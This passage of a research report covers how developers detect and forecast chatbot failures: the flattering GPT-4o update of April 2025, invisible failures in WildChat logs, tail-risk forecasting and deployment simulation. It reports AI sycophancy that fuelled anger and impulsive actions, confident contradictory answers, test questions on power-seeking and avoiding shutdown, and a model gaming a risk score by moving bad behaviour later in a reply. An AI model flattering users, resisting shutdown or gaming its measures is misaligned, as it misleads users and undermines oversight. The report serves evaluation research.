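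### Is it fair to replay another model's conversation?

*DelusionEval* gives the tested model a conversation history containing replies that the model might never have written. If the model had questioned a user's first claim to have supernatural powers, the conversation might have gone differently. Moore, Mock and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a history of replies it didn't write may make a model behave differently than it normally would.

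A model may also treat earlier replies as its own when it did not write them. When Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with random filler, GPT-5.2 in one case apologised for having written garbage. It similarly tended to repeat errors in WildChat conversations, where older models had written the replies it copied. Replaying old conversations can therefore make a model look worse than it is if it would have avoided those errors itself.

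Replaying bad histories can also make a model look better. The old history contains the original chatbot's mistakes, but a new model may have habits that would lead a user astray in other ways. Because the test discards each reply, the new model's own errors also can't build up. In the simple model, replaying bad histories gives some information about $k$, the chance that a model continues to go wrong, but very little about $w$, the chance that it goes wrong in the first place.

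Replay is still a fair test of recovery, which Mehta and colleagues want evaluations to measure separately. With so many users, a popular chatbot will inevitably give some bad replies, and a user who has received one needs the next to be better. A new model may also have to continue from another model's replies when a company updates its chatbot and people return to old conversations.

Researchers can instead keep the real user's messages but put the new model's own replies in the history. Huang and colleagues tried both versions on ordinary conversations. Removing all the replies made the answers somewhat worse when the replies came from the log, but often made little difference when they were the model's own. A model's own replies may do it more harm than another model's, or they may have been less relevant because the users had written their messages in response to the original replies.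 Researchers can only find out where a new model would lead a conversation if a real person or a user simulator responds to what it wrote.

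## Failures that nobody reports

A recognition failure occurs when a model responds badly to users or testers and the bad response doesn't show up in any of the signals the developer tracks. Sometimes the fault even improves those signals. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on some of its users, and their approval helped persuade the company to release a model that flattered people too much.

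### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

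Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning increases whichever reward is easiest to increase, and that the thumbs signal was probably too easy. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who writes a prompt also grades the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

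OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and put a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well in offline evaluations, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

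Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, people at OpenAI knew about the sycophancy before the release.

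OpenAI chose to release the update because it had good numbers, despite a few people's unease. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

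The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because it restored a version from late March that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The first warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. At that time OpenAI searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

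OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and list known limitations when it announces an update. GPT-5.1's goblins, which reached users that November, were a far milder fault, but they suggest that the tests still didn't cover style changes in general.

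### Why a larger trial would not have helped

The flattery was part of ChatGPT's ordinary manner, and users noticed it within two days of the release. People in the A/B test must therefore have met it often, but it counted as a success on the test's measures.

Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the old model's rated replies and 82% of the new model's, and that flattery accounts for the whole difference. With 1,000 ratings for each model, the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 ratings for each, it is more than 11 standard errors, so the larger trial would make the company more confident in wrongly choosing the new model.

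*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that supports the idea that flattery raises such measures. Participants considered hypothetical conflicts with another person and received either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. The table gives the average effect of sycophancy, in points on the study's rating scales.

| What participants rated | Effect of a sycophantic reply |
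|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.63 |
| Likelihood of returning to the AI | +0.82 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.08 |
| Likelihood of trying to repair the conflict | −1.34 |

An A/B test records something like the first two rows but not the last two, where the effects are larger. People were saying what they would do in invented situations, so the sizes may differ in real life. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use, where people gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations that could leave them less able to run their own lives.

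The full release was in effect a much larger trial, and it did reveal the problem. The added users helped because some of them gave OpenAI a new kind of evidence. They posted replies in public, compared them and explained what was wrong. Someone in an A/B test usually doesn't know that the model has changed, and a few strong dislikes can disappear in an average that includes many mild likes.

Lambert also suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed badly only at personal reflection and debate. The trial's average would then have been accurate, and more users would have helped only if OpenAI had examined those kinds of conversation separately, with a measure that didn't reward flattery in them.

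### What ratings leave out

Thumbs ratings also miss most failures, because a user has to notice the failure and bother to click. Suppose 5% of replies fail, users notice a fifth of those failures, and one in 50 of the users who notice clicks. The developer then gets two thumbs-down per 10,000 replies. If an update doubles the failure rate but makes replies so agreeable that users notice only a tenth of the failures, the developer still gets two per 10,000 and sees no change.

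*Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people rarely give chatbots detailed feedback, cites earlier research that found thumbs ratings and short replies noisy, sparse and skewed towards simple acceptance or rejection. A developer can't tell even from a justified thumbs-down whether the answer was false, too long or about the wrong thing.

Asking users to rate every conversation would still leave many failures undetected. The students in the study by Ojewale and colleagues rated every conversation they sent in, and the average was 4.19 out of 5. They gave only 12 of the 194 conversations a 1 or a 2, but 45 had failed, judging by their ratings and notes together. A developer who counted only those low scores as failures would have found at most about a quarter of the 45. The failed conversations averaged 3.02, roughly the middle of the scale.

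Conversations with factual errors had an average rating of 3.57, compared with 2.80 when the model misunderstood the request and 2.60 when the student kept asking without getting a usable answer. The groups are small, and the factual-error group has only seven conversations. But the pattern makes sense, because a misunderstanding annoys people at once, while a factual error bothers them only if they notice it. One student found that ChatGPT had given section numbers from an older edition of a text, but someone who didn't check would have had no reason to rate the answer lower.

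Conversation length is a slightly better clue. Students reported failure in 30% of the conversations in which they sent a follow-up message and 12% of those in which they didn't. Flagging every conversation with a follow-up would have caught about 36 of the 45 failures, but also flagged about 83 conversations that went well. People also send follow-ups when an answer was useful and they want more.

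### Invisible failures in a public log

Potts and Sudhof studied 100,000 WildChat conversations without relying on ratings. Their judge marked 63% of the conversations as failing. Of those failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed.

The labelling has two stages. In the first, a model reads the transcript and tags it with any of 28 signals. Some signals describe the AI's conduct, such as a factual error, false confidence or a failure to do what the user asked. Others describe the user's, such as frustration, an explicit correction or passive acceptance of a wrong answer. Each tag includes a severity, a place in the conversation and supporting evidence. The second stage uses the tags to decide whether there was a failure and whether it was visible, then sorts the invisible failures into eight patterns the researchers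 call archetypes. A conversation can fit more than one archetype.

| Archetype | What happens | Share due mainly to lack of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI presents something wrong or unverified as fact | 5% |
| Silent mismatch | The AI misreads the request and the user doesn't correct it | 4% |
| Drift | The AI follows its own interpretation away from what the user asked for | 4% |
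| Death spiral | The exchange goes round in circles | 3% |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts itself | 15% |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without getting what they wanted and without complaint | 1% |
| Partial recovery | The conversation gets only partly back on track after an error | 5% |
| Mystery failure | The AI doesn't do what the user asked, with no more specific signal | 5% |
| Visible failure, for comparison | The user objects or shows frustration | 20% |

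The last column comes from a follow-up in which Claude Opus 4.6 examined about 1,000 of the failures to determine whether the old model had lacked the knowledge or skill for the task, or had handled the conversation badly, for example by guessing when it should have asked. In the confidence trap, the old model usually lacked some knowledge (81% of cases), but Opus attributed the failure mainly to that gap in only 5%. In most of the others, false confidence made the problem worse.

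If Opus is right, users tend to object when a model can't do the task, and are less likely to object when it does a slightly different one. Visible failures were unusually concentrated in software development, where code that doesn't run exposes the mistake. Potts and Sudhof's later study found that less skilled users also object less often. A developer who sets priorities by counting complaints will therefore hear most about programmers' and experienced users' problems.

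In one of the logged conversations, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT confidently named Baltimore. The user asked for the number and got 348 homicides, then asked about Chicago and got 492. When the user asked again which city had the most homicides, ChatGPT said Chicago. It never acknowledged the contradiction, and the user never complained. The judge labelled this a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel. But the questions read like those of someone who suspected a mistake and was checking, so a failure that is invisible in this sense may still be obvious to the user.

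### How reliable are the labels?

The agreement scores reported earlier test only part of this method. The higher score, 94%, comes from models that worked from the same list of signals, but much of the judging happens when that list is made. When GPT-5.2 extracted the signals in the first stage, far more failures ended up as mystery failures, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to it finding fewer signals. For the study of user skill, they had three models tag each transcript separately before Claude Opus 4.6 combined the results.

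In the follow-up, Opus also checked whether each case was a failure at all. It confirmed 93% and classified another 2% as plausible. This suggests few false alarms, but Opus belongs to the same family as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the original labels, and both may apply a standard that users don't share.

The standard can be demanding. In one of the failures, a user asked ChatGPT for 75-word directions for a teacher leading the first meeting of a group of colleagues. ChatGPT wrote generic directions that went over the limit, without asking about the grade level, the subject or the group's focus. Exceeding the limit was clearly a fault, but whether ChatGPT should also have asked for details depends on what the teacher needed, and some people would have found the generic version useful.

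A walkaway is similarly hard to interpret, because satisfied users leave too. Two students in the study by Ojewale and colleagues took coding problems to ChatGPT. One noted afterwards that ChatGPT had found a small syntax error and fixed the problem. The other gave up because further troubleshooting "was too much work". Without the students' notes, both logs could simply end with an answer from ChatGPT. A judge can tell the two cases apart only by deciding whether that answer worked, often without the user's program or data.

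### A stricter count of invisible failures

About 63% of the conversations in the sample consist of a single exchange (coincidentally the same figure as the failure rate). The user writes nothing after the answer in those conversations, so almost any failure counts as invisible by definition. In conversations where the user wrote again, and so had some opportunity to object, 54.7% of failures were invisible.

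The published figures allow a rough estimate of how this affects the total. Visible and mixed failures make up 21% of all failures, or about 13% of all conversations. In conversations with more than one exchange, they make up 45.3% of failures. If they all occurred in such conversations, then about 29% of all conversations had more than one exchange and failed, including about 16% that failed invisibly.

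| Invisible failures counted | Share of failures | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| In all conversations | 79% | about 50% |
| Only where the user wrote again | 55% of failures in those conversations | about 16% |

So the claim that most failures draw no overt sign still holds, but only narrowly. The evidence does not support the impression that half of all conversations contain a failure nobody would hear about. Even the stricter count errs on the high side in one respect, because it includes failures in the last reply of a longer conversation, after which the user sent no message that could have shown a reaction.

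The same estimate implies that the judge marked more than half of the single exchanges as failures, while the students reported failure in 12% of theirs. The students used newer models and chose what to submit, which could explain much of the gap. Some of the gap may also come from errors the students didn't notice, and some from the judge being stricter than the people who asked the questions.

The WildChat answers are also old. Potts and Sudhof replayed 2,000 of the log's prompts with three current models and labelled the new responses the same way. Failure rates dropped substantially, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the mix of archetypes stayed much the same. Opus had predicted from the old transcripts alone that 94% of the failures it examined involved problems likely to persist in a much more capable model. The replay supports that prediction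 for the kinds of failure, but the prediction would have been far too pessimistic about how often they occur.

The replay provides less evidence about whether people would notice the mistakes, because the users in the log wrote their messages without seeing the new answers. A better model may make fewer mistakes but explain the remaining ones more persuasively, or it may prompt corrections that the old one didn't. Finding out requires people to use the new models.

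### Asking users what happened

The most direct way to learn whether an answer worked is to ask the person who needed it. In the study by Ojewale and colleagues, two researchers read each student's notes before the transcript and counted a failure only if the notes or the rating indicated one. This revealed problems that a judge reading only the transcript could hardly have known about. For example, a research request for 25 sources produced only four useful ones.

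People won't write such notes often. The students were encouraged to report at least one conversation a day and could win a gift card, but they averaged about eight reports in two weeks. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users one question, such as whether the answer did what they needed. Many people would still ignore the question, but because the developer chooses whom to ask, the replies would depend less than thumbs ratings do on who feels like clicking. Measuring the rate of a common failure doesn't take many replies. If 23% of conversations fail, 400 independent replies would measure that rate to within about four percentage points, with 95% confidence.

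An LLM judge can't fully replace the user's account. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models repaired faulty responses with and without the user's feedback, and resolved 9–32% more cases with it. Yet when an LLM judge compared the two repairs, it often preferred the one made without feedback. Sometimes this was reasonable, because both repairs had fixed the fault and the one made without feedback was better overall. But the judge often went wrong on the same cases that the repairing model couldn't fix without feedback. A likely explanation, which the paper offers as speculation, is that the user had supplied information neither model had. If so, giving the judge the user's feedback would help more than using a stronger judge.

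Users can't report an error they haven't noticed. A student given a plausible but wrong answer will tick "yes" when asked whether it helped, and so will someone the model has flattered. To detect these failures, developers need evidence from a later time or from somebody else.

### Waiting for the outcome

Users discover some mistakes within hours or days, when the code crashes, the cited source turns out not to exist or the form is rejected. A developer can ask the user about the answer again after a week, or look in later conversations for signs of a mistake, such as the user returning to undo what an earlier answer told them to do. For personal advice, the wait may be longer, and it is useful to ask what happened with the friend or the job the user wanted advice about.

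In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps with flattery that people tire of, but it may not help when they come to depend on it, since participants in the conflict experiment said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic AI.

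Continued use is therefore a poor measure of good outcomes. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have caused some of the harm, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that measured success by usage would have counted these people as successes. OpenAI still had an incentive to measure success this way, because an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

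An A/B test can separate cause from effect if the company keeps people on the same version for long enough and then asks both groups about their lives as well as about the chatbot. Suppose 1% of users on the old model later regret acting on its advice, and the new model raises this to 1.5%. Detecting the difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 7,700 replies from each group, which is a small number for ChatGPT. Time is the bigger obstacle, because a company that releases updates every couple of months would often have to delay one until the test ended.

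### Reading by experts

Experts can recognise a fault that the user hasn't noticed, and they don't need a huge sample if the fault is common. If one conversation in 20 contains it, a reader who would recognise it needs 59 independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The April testers had far fewer conversations than the A/B test, but some of them sensed a problem that didn't show in its totals.

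They had no way to turn a feeling into evidence. The developer could give readers pairs of conversations, one from the old model and one from the new, without saying which is which, and ask them to describe any consistent difference. If several readers independently wrote that one version praises weak ideas, the developer could define that behaviour, have a judge count it in a much larger sample, and weigh the result against the thumbs ratings. Readers would need to see whole conversations with users' real histories, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

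It is less clear how much weight to give readers who can't explain their unease. Lambert points out that new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to describe, and that researchers naturally trust what they can measure. A company that stopped a release whenever a tester disliked the model's tone might release very little. One notorious case in which testers were right isn't enough to show how often their doubts are justified. Companies could find out by recording testers' objections, including those to models that later proved fine.

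## Forecasting rare failures from a small test set

Once someone has recognised and defined a failure, a developer still needs to know how often users will meet it. A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on that frequency, because it records each answer as a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same prompts by measuring how close each one comes to causing the failure.

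### From pass or fail to a probability

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so every prompt has an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a single answer shows a given behaviour. If $p$ is 1% for a failure, a test that samples one answer will almost certainly record a pass, but 1,000 answers to the same prompt will contain about ten failures. For some behaviours, the developer can calculate $p$ without sampling any answers. A model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next, and multiplying the probabilities of each successive piece of a particular sentence gives the exact chance that the model will write it, even if that chance is one in a million.

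Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities ($p$), and Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a $p$ of at least 0.001, and the top 0.1% (a single prompt) at least 0.01. As prompts become ten times rarer, $-\log p$ (natural log) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be 3.07 for the top 0.01% and 2.05 for the top 0.001%, which gives a $p$ of about 0.046 and 0.13. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour about one time in eight.

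The full method converts each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and turns a constant rate of shrinking into steps of equal size. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. For high scores, the method assumes a straight line with a negative slope $a$:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The developer fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score $\psi_n$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the developer sets $S$ to $1/n$ and solves:

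$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distribution. For the Gumbel family, $\log S$ is close to a straight line in the tail. A straight line forecasts too low for the second family, which has heavier tails, and too high for the third, which has a hard upper limit. The theory doesn't determine which family fits a language model. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly models' prediction errors fall during training, and then tested whether it worked.

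### Three measures of risk

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ prompts that users send. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers each prompt once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 10,000 prompts has a $p$ of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is 0.0001 and no prompt comes near the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. For a failure like ChatGPT's data-deleting macro, the aggregate risk matters most, because a single failure does the damage. The behaviour frequency is more useful for finding prompts that fail routinely.

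### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments concerned misuse. A model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 kinds of hazardous information. The elicitation probability was usually the chance that a prompt would produce one specific short answer. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts as a test set and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low in 72%.

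The table converts the average errors into factors, so an error of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 50 | 230 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

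The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, although 72% of them were within a factor of ten. The rest must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The absolute errors were small, below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. Larger tests reduced the average factor from about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

The last two rows come from an experiment much closer to ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as medicine, sales and education, in a variety of tones. The researchers measured how each system prompt affected the same model's answers to 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency offers the model a choice between analysing data for existing policies and creating new ones, and the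 second option counts as power-seeking. None of the system prompts was an attack, and only the context varied, as it does in a long-tail interaction failure.

The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and were too low in 24% of cases. They were less accurate on the questions where forecasting would be most useful, those for which no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The average error on these questions was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. The option a model chooses in a quiz may also be a poor guide to what it would do in an open-ended task.

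### What ten points can support

In these experiments, forecasts of worst-query risk covered at most 900 times as many prompts as the test, and forecasts of aggregate risk covered at most 5,000 times as many. To forecast one day of ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic from 1,000 test prompts, a developer must extend the line by a factor of 2.6 million, and a small error in the slope then changes the forecast a great deal. The table repeats the worked example with different values for the top 0.1%.

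| $p$ for the top 0.1% | Forecast for the top 0.001% | Share of prompts with $p$ above 0.5 | Such prompts in 2.6 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.04 | 1 in 46 billion | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 1 in 47 million | 56 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 1 in 1.1 million | 2,400 |

Depending on whether one measurement is doubled or halved, the forecast ranges from one such prompt every two or three weeks to thousands a day. The real fit varies less because it uses ten points, but the highest point still depends on which prompts happened to be in the test.

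Ten points are also far too few to check whether the line is straight. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of text from small open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to make the tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller. A standard test of fit did not detect a problem in the pilot, even with 100 points in the tail.

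Zhou's larger sample partly supports the Gumbel assumption. After the scores were rescaled to remove their upper limit, two models had tails consistent with the Gumbel family. Two others had slightly shorter tails, which would make a straight-line forecast too high. However, these were toxicity scores for one answer per prompt, on a different scale from $\psi$, so elicitation probabilities may behave differently.

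### When the test lacks the prompts that matter

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same synthetic pool, so their results show that the forecast can work for more prompts of the same kind, but not whether it works for new kinds. The forecast can also fail when test and deployment prompts have the same distribution. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind that often causes the failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 prompts from users will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the common prompts, and the forecast may be far too low.

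Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better for larger models.

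Those figures are a harsh measure of the method, because the test had only 44 prompts and the researchers reported the size with the worst result for each model. Larger tests gave mixed results. For one small model, forecasts of a similar offensive-word score in a deployment ten times the size of the test were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Forecasts of the length and general toxicity of WildChat's replies were too high on average. A developer therefore can't assume that a forecast will err by being too high, which is the safer error.

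Forecasts are less reliable when the test prompts differ from those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can look almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, because those measures give almost no weight to one prompt in a million. A developer who has grounds to think that high-scoring prompts are at most ten times as common in real use as in the test can compensate by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, that raises the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.046 to 0.13. But test results can't support that assumption for contexts the test doesn't contain.

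Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. They fine-tune it on many small tests, each paired with a larger set of prompts, and penalise the gap between the forecast and the result. Their first runs on WildChat prompts made the forecasts much more accurate, but the models they checked then replied to ordinary requests mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error to about a third and left the model answering 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by moving the bad behaviour to a later part of the reply that the score doesn't measure.

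The developer must also name the behaviour in advance and be able to detect it. A forecast for hazardous information would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery. When detecting the behaviour takes judgment, false alarms limit how low a probability the developer can measure. If an LLM judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, every prompt will appear to have an elicitation probability of at least about 0.001. That is as high as the probability for the top 1% of prompts in the worked example, so the judge's mistakes could hide much of the tail that the developer wants to measure.

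### Importance sampling for a single prompt

Estimating a $p$ of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers, and the developer must repeat this for hundreds of prompts. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by measuring the chance that the model produces one fixed sentence, but that measure leaves out every other way of saying the same thing.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Let $P(y)$ be the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, $Q(y)$ the altered model's probability, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. With $k$ answers from the altered model, the estimate is

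$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered model fails 20% of the time. In 500 answers, the altered model produces about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure on average, so the total is about 0.05 failures in 500 answers, which matches the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, they would contain no failures 95% of the time.

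In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling, adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards the unwanted behaviour. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from brute-force sampling. Most of their prompts were harmful requests, but they also used innocent leading questions that might draw out flattery or invented facts from two small open models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling throughout, and it helped most when the failures were rare.

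The same researchers had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick anyone. The rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use in predicting the probability for the next user's wording. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But this test was easy, because both groups contained versions of the same requests and the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first.

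If the original model can fail in several ways and the altered one almost never produces one of them, importance sampling will usually give too low an estimate, and nothing in the sample will show the error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the altered model to make the event more likely while penalising it for straying too far from the original. For their simplest events, such as certain words appearing in a text, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the probability was below 1 in 10 million. They chose events whose true probability they could check independently, and the larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. Estimating the chance of a subtle conversational failure in a leading model is much harder.

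Other methods work without an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem to be leading to the failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and chemistry. Yang and colleagues tried its search method, which changes an answer bit by bit, and found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

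An accurate $p$ for one prompt is most useful when many people send that prompt. The viral Midjourney prompt opened 145,547 WildChat conversations, so a failure with a $p$ of 1 in 10,000 would have happened about 15 times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of prompts that will fail at least once in many tries. They designed the method for attackers who keep trying, but the arithmetic is the same when ordinary users repeat a prompt. Using 100 tries per prompt, they forecast the share after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

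### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which the answer to each input is fixed and only the input varies. Their models always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The task, which they call low-probability estimation, was to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running the models on over four billion inputs. The estimation methods they tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

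One approach, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that make the model produce the target token and then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. The other, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such an input. Its main version records the model's internal activations on many inputs, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this would yield over four billion artificial activations. The estimated probability is the share of them that would produce the target token.

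Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton describe a model for which no search will find an input that produces a chosen output. The model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. The chance of a given code is still easy to estimate by treating all codes as equally likely. Some failures of real models may be similarly hard to trigger on purpose.

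The experiments were much simpler than conversations with users. The models had at most four layers, the input tokens were drawn independently, and the behaviour was a single token. Even in this setting, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their own method, which also uses activations, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six successive one-in-ten steps. It was usually more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because its estimates were too high. A developer who worries more about missing a failure than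 about a false alarm might reasonably prefer it.

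## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Test prompts predict how a model will behave after release only as well as they resemble what users will send. A company that already runs a chatbot can match real use very closely by having the unreleased model write the next reply in users' recent conversations. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and published its main results in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the method's forecasts for three ChatGPT models with what those models did after release.

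### The five steps

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent traffic with the current model. For each message it keeps the conversation prefix and discards everything that came afterwards.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
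4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the LLM judge's instructions for each kind, and counts the flags. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels replies from real traffic, and the developer compares the two rates.

Suppose the new model answers 200,000 prefixes and the judge flags 40 replies for inventing the result of a web search. The forecast is then 20 per 100,000 replies. If the judge later flags 30 per 100,000 in real traffic, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 45 per 100,000 would have been off by the same factor.

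The same judge labels both sets of replies, so the last step checks only how well the simulation predicts the judge's flags. If half of the flags were false alarms both before and after release, the forecast could match the rate of flags after release perfectly and still be twice the true failure rate.

The new model writes a single reply to each prefix, and no user answers it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found that this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

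### Which conversations OpenAI used

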